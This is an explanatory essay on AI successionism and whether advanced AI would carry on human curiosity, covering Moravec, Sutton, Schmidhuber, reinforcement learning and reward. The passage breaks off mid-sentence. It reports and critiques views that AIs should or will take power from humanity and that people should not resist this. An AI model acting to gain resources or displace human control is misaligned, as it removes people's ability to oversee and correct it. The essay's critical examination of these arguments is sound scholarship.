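# Will Advanced AI Carry On Human Curiosity and Exploration?

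## The claim and its five steps

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect AI systems to replace humans as the beings that shape the future, and they welcome this. Part of the appeal for them is that AI systems would keep exploring and understanding the universe, in places no human could reach and perhaps long after the last human had died. Such a replacement is usually called succession, whether or not any humans survive it. A successionist believes that succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it.

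Three researchers are central to the debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, calls future robots "our progeny" and thinks humans should give them every advantage and then "bow out". Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, and encouraged people to think positively about it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving AI since the 1980s, predicted in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay, that curious AIs with their own goals will spread through the galaxy while humans play no significant part.

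Their arguments depend on curiosity to different degrees. In Schmidhuber's account, it drives the whole process. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) describes machines that "share our goals and values", which presumably include curiosity. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton argued for succession without predicting that the successors would be curious. He praised the human curiosity behind people's attempts, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds, and he counts AI as a success of that effort.

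### Five steps

None of the three sets the argument out as a chain, which makes it easy to miss how much has to go right. Taken apart, the claim looks like this:

1. Advanced AIs will investigate the world. They will gather observations, test ideas and build better models of how things work.
2. They will value doing so for its own sake, and not only for what the knowledge lets them do.
3. The motive will survive self-modification and competition. AIs that can rewrite their own programs, and that have rivals for energy and matter, will keep it.
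4. It will turn to the cosmos, and not only to mathematics, say, or to simulated worlds.
5. All this continues what was best in humanity.

The first four steps are predictions, but the last is a value judgement that observing machines could not settle. The uncertainties also compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). The 80 percent is made up, but with other figures too, a person can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

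The successionists' own forecasts show where the argument might fail. Schmidhuber expects a great variety of AIs with "partially conflicting (and quickly evolving) utility functions", a utility function being the measure of success that an AI tries to maximise. If those measures evolve quickly under intense competition, successionists need to explain why curiosity would be among the ones that last. Moravec expects a wave of robots to colonize space and then give way to "increasingly pure thinking stuff", which might find its own thoughts more interesting than studying galaxies.

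The final step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Suppose humanity dies out, and a million years later explorers from another star, who never heard of humans, map the Milky Way out of interest. They are curious, their curiosity has lasted, and they direct it at the cosmos. Yet it would be odd to say that they carried on human curiosity, because nothing connects them to humanity. Successionists need to explain what connection a successor must have.

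### Knowing for a purpose and knowing for its own sake

People most often skip the step from investigating to valuing investigation, which rests on an old distinction in philosophy. An agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) has a final value if it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental value if it wants something only as a means to something else. A commuter learns the railway timetable to catch the train, while a railway enthusiast may learn the same timetable for pleasure. The commuter has no need to go beyond one line, but the enthusiast goes on to study the branch lines, including those that closed decades ago.

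Saying that a machine "wants" a result can mean just that it picks the actions that bring about that result in many different situations, and need not imply that the machine feels anything.

A machine could have one final value, the number of roof tiles in existence. Making tiles takes raw material and heat, and most of the accessible matter and energy is in stars, so the machine would study stars. It would build telescopes larger than any that humans built, work out how long each star will burn, model how silicon and aluminium form in stellar interiors, and send out probes to check the models. A human astronomer watching this would think it was the greatest research programme in history, and the machine would indeed be investigating the world superbly.

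However, the machine does not value knowledge for its own sake. It ignores any galaxy receding too fast for a probe to reach, unless it can learn something about nearer stars from the galaxy's light. It investigates only questions whose answers could change how it makes tiles. Once it expects another observation to reduce the total number of tiles it can make, it stops observing and breaks up the telescopes for material.

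This may not matter to a reader who cares only about how much knowledge exists, since the tile-maker would know more astrophysics than humanity ever did. But the point at which it stops inquiring doesn't depend on whether anything is left to discover. People who speak of machines carrying on human curiosity also seem to have the motive in mind as well as the knowledge it produces, and few of them would be satisfied with a galaxy turned into roof tiles, even if the tile-maker had learned a great deal about the stars.

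Where might a final value for inquiry come from? One possible source is training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action and a program returns a number, the reward. The training process then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high rewards become likelier. What counts is usually a sum over time and not the next reward alone:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and so on. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The reward signal contains only the reward values, with no explanation of what the designer had in mind.

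An agent that earns one point per tile may investigate clay because doing so leads to tiles, but a designer can also reward an agent directly for learning something new. Schmidhuber has worked on this second approach since 1990, under the name "artificial curiosity", and describes AIs that "derive rewards from" inventing and solving new problems of their own.

Even rewarding an agent for learning does not guarantee that it will have learning as a final value. The reward is the score used in training, while a final value is something the trained agent goes on to pursue, including in situations that never came up in training. An agent rewarded for learning might come to value learning, the reward itself, or some habit that accompanied learning in training but does not accompany it elsewhere.

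A trait is convergent if most sufficiently intelligent agents would come to have it, whatever their origin. Investigation as a means is a strong candidate, since accurate knowledge helps with almost any goal, including making tiles. It is therefore fairly easy to grant that advanced AIs will investigate the world. But this doesn't show that they will care about investigating for its own sake, because the usefulness of knowledge is enough to explain why they do it. To show that AIs will hold investigation as a final value, the successionist must argue either that intelligence brings curiosity with it or that people will give AIs curiosity, by design or by passing on their own culture.

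### Three claims that people run together

People discussing succession tend to mix up three claims: that it will happen, that it would be good, and that the successors will be curious. Each can be true without the others, and some people accept only one or two of them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2023 that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", as Nautilus reported. He was making a hedged forecast, without saying he welcomed it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who went further and could see no option other than rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He firmly believes in succession, but he is resigned to it and doesn't welcome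 it, so he is not a successionist in any useful sense.

Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it, but he argues for the two claims separately. He gave Patel his reasons for thinking it inevitable, added that the outcome could still be good or bad, and only then turned to how people should feel about it. This is the right order, because the fact that something is bound to happen is a reason to prepare for it but not a reason to be glad.

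A successor could be curious and still be one that nobody should want. Schmidhuber said in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that AIs will be "super interested in us" for as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. He meant this as reassurance, but whether it is reassuring depends on the kind of interest, since researchers are also interested in the laboratory mice they experiment on.

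The claim about curiosity is therefore meant to move people from thinking succession will happen to thinking it would be good, by naming something valuable that would outlast us. People who think succession is coming regardless can take the claim as a consolation, or perhaps as a guide to what kind of machine to build. But if humanity still has a choice, as others think, the claim has to serve as a reason to give up control, and it needs much stronger support.

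### How far successionism has spread

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described the successionists as a movement. In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who also hosts a podcast with an interview series of the same title, organised the event. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers.

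Faggella's speech, which drew loud applause, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He valued conscious experience, including kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine. Samuel does not mention inquiry when describing the speech, so the audience was not necessarily applauding the hope for a curious successor.

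The guests disagreed about what should happen to people. At drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to humans merging with AI, which would then control its own evolution and ours, though he granted that not everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Others were transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn *Homo sapiens* into something better and keep some version of humanity going. At least one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, rejected the premise and argued that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

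Samuel concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

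This shows that successionists have access to powerful people, but it is weaker evidence that powerful people share their view. Carson's presence proves that someone could attend the symposium and reject its thesis, and an investor may like e/acc for its impatience with regulation without wanting humans to be replaced. Faggella's joke about the only room in the country also suggests that the view has not gone mainstream.

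Other observers put the numbers lower. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's June 2026 summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Sun has met AI researchers who hold the view but does not think it is common in the labs. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes as a former believer and calls the camp "growing, but still small". Press coverage can make the camp look larger and more extreme than it is. In October 2025 David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", excerpts of which appear in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Frank Landymore then summarised the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. That headline is much stronger than the article, which describes the figures only as "pretty okay with" such an end.

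Musk may have changed sides. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humans. The post can be read that way, but it doesn't have to be, since a species could send machines to the stars and stay at home itself.

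The number of successionists depends on the definition. Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term excludes too many people, because many technologists reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to supplant our biological species, as long as these are transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres's definition includes much of Silicon Valley, whereas a narrow one covers only a small group. Sutton's forecast covers both augmented humans and AIs, so he presumably wouldn't draw a sharp line between them either.

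Its influence may not depend much on its size. Sun argues that so few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI that their private beliefs and preferences could shape decisions that affect everyone.

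## Moravec's argument that machines inherit human culture

Hans Moravec both built robots and predicted their future. He made his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, and from 1980 he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that intelligent machines will take over from humans and that people should think of them as their children. He updated the argument a decade later in *Robot*.

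### Culture outruns the genes

Moravec's argument starts from the fact that humans inherit culture as well as genes. He describes culture as information that people generate and store outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and, most importantly, computers. Culture changes much faster than genes because a useful mutation spreads only as its carriers have offspring, whereas a useful idea can cross a continent in a few years. Inventions since movable type have further sped up the spread of ideas.

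So far culture has needed human bodies, because people have to read the books and repair the presses. Moravec thinks this is temporary. Machines do more of the upkeep every year, and he expects that they will eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". He calls this a genetic takeover, after which "our DNA will find itself out of a job". The title of Brad Leithauser's New Yorker review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), describes Moravec's attitude fairly well.

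One reason for the attitude is that most of what a person has learned is lost at death, even though their genes usually survive in children and relatives. "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us," Moravec writes. If what matters about people is their minds, a machine that takes over the contents of those minds looks like a better heir than a grandchild who has to learn from scratch.

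Moravec moves from a forecast to a recommendation by arguing that the machines descend from us, and that decent parents want their children to do well and outlive them. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him for Wired, he said that robots will be "a continuation of us" and will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He also gave the practical reason that sooner or later there will be an ice age, a disease or a large comet that humans in their present form can't deal with, and their successors might survive it.

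Moravec's recommendation depends on comparing machines to children, but his forecast doesn't show that the comparison holds. Machines could take over all of human culture without being its rightful heirs. Sutton treats calling AIs our offspring as a choice, whereas Moravec seems to treat it as a fact about where they come from. Moravec's argument therefore depends heavily on what they actually receive from us.

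### What the machines receive

Moravec describes two routes. The first is teaching. Intelligent machines will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", he writes in a passage of *Robot* quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999). He set out the stages in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), written between the two books:

| Generation | Decade | Million instructions per second | New ability |
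|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Finds its way around and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Simulates the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Reasons about the simulation |

Moravec based his figures for computing power on the retina. He compared its circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer vision programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion calculations per second. He multiplied this by ten thousand for the whole brain, which gives ten trillion calculations per second, about a third of what he assigned to his fourth generation of machines.

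The robots acquire likes and dislikes in the second generation, through what Moravec calls conditioning modules, separate programs that make recent actions more or less likely in future. One might punish the robot for hitting something, and another might reward it for finishing a task quickly. This is reinforcement learning, with several small programs supplying the rewards. By the fourth generation, a person can give the robot a purpose in words, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and it will work out the steps itself.

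The other route is mind uploading, copying the workings of a particular person's brain into a computer. In the procedure Moravec imagines in *Mind Children*, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation and check that they feel the same. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one.

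A robot that learns from people gets their skills, but its likes and dislikes come from its conditioning modules. An upload, if the procedure works, gets everything the brain was doing, including its motives, so a curious person's upload would also be curious, at least at first.

### Why they go into space

Moravec explains the expansion into space mostly through taxes. He expects human voters to tax fully automated companies to support a retired human race. Ordinary goods will be too cheap to make much profit, so to pay the tax, each company must keep inventing new products faster than its rivals. That takes enormous research projects, and voters will put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth. It will be cheaper to do the research in space, where a company can land a small "seed" colony on an asteroid and let it build a laboratory from local material.

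Some of the parent companies then fail, leaving their space divisions with no owner, no customers and nobody to update the laws in their software. Humans who want to become machines join these divisions in space, because Moravec would require them to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. He calls both groups "Exes". They trade designs, rebuild themselves, and absorb neighbours who fall behind. Some defend territory in the solar system, while others travel on to nearby stars.

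Curiosity plays very little part in Moravec's account. The companies do research because their competitors do, and according to The Futurist's summary of *Robot*, they explore the solar system for sources of power. Moravec includes "answers to satisfy any curiosity" among the products they will sell, but the curiosity belongs to the human customers. He lists wanderlust among the Exes' character traits, alongside aggressiveness and contentment. Nobody can fully work out the long-term effects of these traits beforehand, so he leaves open whether wanderlust would help an Ex survive.

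The nearest thing to a built-in drive is a device in *Mind Children* for robots that get stuck repeating an action. A robot that finds a door closed may knock forever. Moravec compares it to a wasp that drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside while she opens the entrance, and repeats the whole routine each time an experimenter moves the caterpillar. His remedy is a module that detects repetition and sends a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot gains "the ability to become bored". Boredom only makes the robot stop knocking, which Moravec says frees it for "other pending tasks or inactivity". It doesn't lead the robot to find out what is behind the door, as curiosity would.

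Moravec does predict that the machines will be interested in one subject, humans. "We are their past," he told Platt, comparing their interest in us to ours in the origins of life on Earth. Platt thought he said this almost as an article of faith. Such interest would be real curiosity, or at least historical interest, but nothing in the story about taxes and competition explains where it would come from.

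Moravec himself values exploration, though. *Mind Children* closes with the image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, borrowed from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Moravec says that humans have acquired partial sight and can guide the watchmaker's hand. He recommends guiding it towards "further improved vision", so that new worlds may come into view. He is proposing a goal to his human readers, not forecasting what machines will want.

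### Does descent bring likeness?

Platt explains Moravec's confidence by comparing future AIs to children. The AIs will develop from the programming that humans first gave them, as a child develops from its parents' DNA, so they should keep many human priorities and values.

Machines differ from children in an important way. A child gets an upbringing from its parents, but it also gets a brain that evolution equipped with drives long before there was any culture to pass on. Babies grab things and put them in their mouths without being taught. Parents can raise a child to love astronomy partly because the child already wants to know what things are. A machine may learn astronomy without having that drive, just as a large library holds more human culture than any person does without being curious.

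Curiosity in particular seems to come from human genes, since rats and crows also investigate unfamiliar objects without any written culture to encourage it. Culture has added to human curiosity through telescopes, universities and the idea that a question can be worth a lifetime's work. But if the underlying drive is biological, the genetic takeover discards the part of the human inheritance that successionists most want to keep, unless someone builds it into the machines.

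Moravec's own writings support this worry. He expects a company's intelligence to have immensely powerful modules for reasoning and simulation, and much simpler conditioning modules that define which outcomes are desirable. So the same knowledge could serve almost any set of desires. He relies on this when he explains how to keep superior machines in bondage. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans have inherited needs, "but a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". Engineers who can choose whether a robot enjoys servitude can also choose whether it enjoys finding things out.

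Moravec is also willing to drop some human drives. In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), he calls the senses, and the instincts that use them, increasingly a liability, "demanding entertainment rather than providing useful services". Plenty of human curiosity would fit that description, such as watching birds or reading about dinosaurs, which rarely has any practical benefit.

Moravec has a fairly good reply. Exes can't foresee the effects of changing their own characters, so he expects each to keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles and change only the detailed design around it. He therefore thinks humans who become machines would probably stay decent, and he asks why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. A reputation for honesty would also help them in trade.

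The same caution might protect curiosity, but only in a machine that already had it. By the same reasoning, Moravec expects the former companies, or Exes, to keep much of their corporate law. Even their constitutions slowly evolve, as Exes with more effective ones become more common. An online post, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, concludes that mind children won't think or feel like humans because they face different survival problems. That doesn't necessarily follow, since different problems can have the same solution. But a machine's motives do need their own explanation, because descent tells us only where its knowledge came from.

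### Machines that learn from human writing

Moravec expected robots to learn to see and move first and to reason like people last. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, instead began with human writing, which has given his argument a modern version. The AI company researcher at Faggella's symposium, who expected the human spirit to live on in AIs, was relying on this version.

There is more to this than a metaphor. In the first stage of training, a language model sees a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). The training process then scores it by how much the actual next word surprised it:

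surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A word given a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a word given one chance in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. Moravec explains the same measure in *Mind Children* with a children's story about a cat. The cat's fur and claws are almost uninformative because readers expect them, but a hat and a gun are informative because they are unlikely. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average surprise over an enormous amount of human writing.

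Knowing something about what excites astronomers helps in predicting how an excited astronomer's letter will continue. A good enough predictor therefore has to learn patterns of human motivation as well as facts. This goes well beyond storing texts, as a library does, and it gives the modern argument a mechanism that Moravec's version lacked.

But training rewards the model just as much for predicting what a bored clerk or a swindler would write. The model has to represent curiosity along with every other motive people have written about, much as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. It can't act on all of these motives, because they conflict. Later training, in which developers reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, heavily influences which ones the finished system acts on.

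This reply is strong, but people can take it too far. If wanting depends on what a system does rather than what it feels, then a system that behaved like a curious person everywhere, even when this interfered with its other goals, would be curious in the sense that matters here. A novelist writing a miser, by contrast, stops being one when the chapter is finished. People can therefore test by experiment whether a model keeps investigating when nothing in its instructions calls for it.

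### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Moravec's best-known early critics were more concerned with what would become of people than with curiosity. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the comparison but gives no reasoning for it. As reported, it is a criticism of what the book might lead to, and it could be fair even if every forecast in the book were correct.

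Moravec's answers to Platt suggest how he would have responded to the charge. He didn't regard the outcome as humanity's demise, because the robots would continue us. When Platt asked about people who don't want this kind of progress, Moravec said that "they'll get used to it", and that nobody would force it on them, since they could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot and later whether to upgrade. The first answer assumes the disputed kinship between humans and robots. The second confuses buying a household robot with agreeing to be replaced, and people who never bought one would be replaced too.

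The mathematician Roger Penrose criticised the argument more fully in *Matter Over Mind*, his February 1990 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. He found the brain surgery horrific and thought the patient's test might not work. The patient might not notice the removal of a small part of the brain, and as the surgeon removed more, there would be less of the patient left to notice anything. Awareness could therefore fade away while every check came out fine. If so, the method that seems most likely to preserve human motives might preserve only the behaviour.

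Penrose also thought it a great pity that Moravec took for granted that thinking is computation, without even telling readers that this is controversial. He distinguished three positions:

- Thinking is computation, and any machine that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. This is Moravec's view.
- A computer could reproduce everything the brain does but would not be conscious. Penrose associated this view with the philosopher John Searle.
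- The brain does something that no computation can reproduce, so computers will never have genuine understanding or intelligence. This is Penrose's own view.

Penrose's and Searle's objections affect the case for a curious successor at different points. If Penrose is right, the case fails at the start, because computers would never understand the universe and humans would stay in charge. His position is the easiest of the three to test, since every original discovery by a computer counts against it, unless computers can make discoveries without understanding them. If Searle is right, machines could investigate the whole galaxy, but we would have put the conscious beings on this planet under the rule of what Penrose called "insentient robots". Even if all the predictions about exploration came true, many people would still deny that anything of humanity's had continued.

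Penrose also distrusted evolution among machines. He pointed out that natural selection has been acting on living things for billions of years, and he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a new version of it running in computers. His main complaint, though, was that Moravec did not make clear which parts of the book were established science and which were wild speculation. He rejected, for example, the speculation that future computers could work out the past in every detail and so bring back the dead.

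Moravec wrote Penrose an open letter the same month, later published as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992). He answered Searle's position in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), after a reviewer in The New York Times had called Searle's best-known argument devastating. Searle imagines a person who holds an intelligent conversation by following rules by rote, without understanding a word of it. Moravec replied that the person would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of conversation. Nobody can picture a process on that scale, so we have a reason to distrust our intuitions about the scenario, but this doesn't show that the process would involve any understanding.

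Moravec told Platt that a robot could behave as if it were conscious and claim to be, and asked how anyone could then prove that it wasn't. Perhaps nobody could, but Moravec is asking humanity to give way to robots, and people could reasonably want some positive evidence that the robots are conscious before agreeing to that.

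## Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and welcome

Richard Sutton expects machines that would inherit much less from humans than Moravec's would. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto turned reinforcement learning into a research field and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that methods that exploit ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He suspects that machines that learn from their own experience will likewise overtake language models, because language models learn from a finite stock of human writing. He told an MIT audience that he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Such a machine could still read human books, but nobody would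 have trained it to imitate the people who wrote them, so any curiosity it had would need another source.

### The four premises

Sutton gave Patel his argument for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
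4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AIs or AI-augmented humans will succeed us, and called the four steps "clear and sure to happen". He used the same premises in a keynote speech in Shanghai that month, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported.

Sutton's argument relies on humanity's present disunity to rule out a deliberate halt to AI, but its conclusion follows only if that disunity lasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, agrees with Sutton that people should steer towards good futures, but doesn't accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate. Countries can agree on a single prohibition without sharing a point of view. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy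 the ozone layer, while agreeing about very little else. Halting AI would be much harder, because a country that secretly carried on might gain an enormous advantage. The premise may well turn out to be right, but it isn't certain.

Sutton's own campaigning suggests as much. "We just have to resist the calls for centralised control," he said in Singapore, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), but resistance would be unnecessary if such control were impossible. He could reply that failed attempts at control also do damage, but he warned specifically that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian, which they could do only if they succeeded.

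The premise about understanding is stronger than the argument needs, because engineers might build a superintelligence without knowing how it works, and it could still gain power. Sutton had earlier estimated a one-in-four chance of something like human-level AI by 2030 and a one-in-two chance by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Someone could accept those odds and still doubt that anyone will understand how such an AI works.

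Sutton's premise that power goes to the most intelligent is also not obviously true. Among humans it often doesn't, since wealth, allies and official position count for a lot. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it presumably did between humans and chimpanzees. At a 2023 event in Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance. This is compatible with his premise, because AIs could gain most of the power and leave humans in peace. But the premise covers only who gets the power, and people deciding how to feel about succession will mostly want to know how AIs would use it.

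The conclusion also leaves open whether AIs or augmented humans will take over. This matters a great deal for curiosity because augmented humans would presumably already have it, while AIs would have to acquire it.

### His reasons for welcoming it

Sutton welcomes succession partly because he thinks AI would complete the long human effort to understand the mind. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he calls this "maybe the greatest scientific prize of all time" and compares it to Darwin's discovery of how evolution works. He also calls understanding intelligence "one of the few great goods in the universe" in *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), a profile by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific advisor.

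This is a good reason to study intelligence, but not yet a reason to welcome succession, because people could learn how the mind works and remain in charge. Sutton ties the study of intelligence more closely to succession by including creation in the goal. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes that goal as understanding intelligence well enough to create beings of greater intelligence, or to become them. Creating such beings is still different from handing control to them.

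Succession might also happen without the understanding that Sutton prizes. He complained to Patel that language models are so complex that we don't really know what information they have taken in. If such a system took over, humanity would lose control and get no such understanding in return. People might not understand the machines Sutton prefers much better. He told the MIT audience that the core of a general intelligence might fit into "five pages of code", as The Tech reported. The designers would understand that code, but the machine would have learned nearly everything else for itself.

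For his other reason, Sutton considers succession from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent beings without knowing what intelligence is. A designer understands the thing designed, and so can change it in ways and at speeds that replication doesn't allow. AIs are designed, but they could also design, and might eventually design all later AIs. Sutton calls this the "age of design" and counts it among four great stages of the universe. Dust gave rise to stars, stars made planets on which life could begin, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks we should be proud of our part in this.

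However, Sutton also expects AIs to replicate. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas one AI could learn and then serve as the starting point for the next. "We'll just copy the agent and keep learning from there," he said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about his new company, Oak Lab. If nobody fully understands what the first agent has learned, copying it is replication by his own definition, though much faster than biological replication.

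A stage isn't better because it comes later. If bacteria replaced all complex life on a planet, the planet would enter a new stage too. According to BetaKit, Sutton has said that part of humans' role in the universe is to create machines that will design new things in turn. But someone has to assign a role of this kind, and the universe doesn't assign roles. Landymore finds it inconsistent to call humanity an expendable stepping stone while also giving it an important place in the cosmic scheme. The age of design could be better than the age of life only because of what the designed beings would do or experience. Their curiosity might be part of what makes it better, but Sutton's description of the stages doesn't include curiosity.

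### From 2023 to 2026

Sutton's emphasis has changed over the years. In the summer of 2023 he gave several talks on the subject, including a keynote called "AI Succession" for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 7 July, according to a list of his talks copied by the Korean blog fishpoint. At the Toronto event two weeks earlier, he talked mostly about how humans should treat AIs. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define them. He suggested regarding some AIs as citizens rather than tools, but not systems such as self-driving vehicles. He argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". Rifat reports that he also asked people not to resist the rise of AI, since humans are not the final or ultimate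 beings.

By 2025 he was putting more weight on the good of the universe. His talk that May, published as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), was his first large public presentation after the Turing Award. In June he told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", NUS reported. He was more careful with Patel in September and allowed for "less good outcomes, bad outcomes". In October he told the Wall Street Journal that humans are the most interesting part of the universe "right now". According to Landymore, he thought it would be OK for us to go if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition would be hard to establish, because someone would have to know what the best universe is.

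In the abstract of his February 2026 lecture at UCLA, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Here he infers that people should welcome AI because it is inevitable, a mistake he had avoided in the September interview.

The Tech's report of Sutton's MIT lecture in May 2026 covers how to build a superintelligent agent and doesn't mention succession. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, the interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied, adding that the world would become more exciting for humans. He may not have changed his mind, since people could lead interesting lives without being in charge. But this answer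 is more modest than his talk of a new stage of the universe, and it may be easier to present to investors.

### Where curiosity comes in

None of the four premises mentions curiosity, and they would apply equally well to a superintelligence whose only goal was to produce roof tiles. The link to curiosity comes from Sutton's account of intelligence, and he gives more than one. Early in the interview with Patel, he said that the problem of intelligence "is to understand your world". On this account, a more intelligent successor understands more, almost by definition. But a few minutes later he endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Wang (2025) reports in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* that Sutton told the Shanghai conference that an agent's intelligence is how well it can predict and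 influence the signals it receives, above all its reward. Under these last two definitions, understanding is a means to something else.

The details of reinforcement learning fit the second account better. Sutton describes an agent with four parts. Its policy chooses what to do, its value function predicts how much reward is coming, its perception keeps track of the situation, and its transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The agent improves by comparing successive predictions, a method called temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent:

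δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

V(old) and V(new) are the predicted future reward before and after a move, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. If a chess program captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning goes up. This makes δ positive, and the program becomes more likely to play such moves again, so the goal of winning can guide each move long before the game ends.

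Sutton makes the good point that the agent learns its transition model from everything it senses, not just from reward. A machine with a dull goal can therefore still build up a rich picture of the world. But the policy determines what the machine observes, and the reward shapes the policy. A machine that earns reward only by winning at chess may learn a great deal about its opponents' habits, but it has no reason to look at anything that doesn't help it win, such as the view from a window.

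So the choice of reward matters enormously, and the method doesn't make that choice. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton said when Patel asked what a general agent would be rewarded for. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. He then added that there "should be a component having to do with your increasing understanding" of the environment. His suggestion amounts to this:

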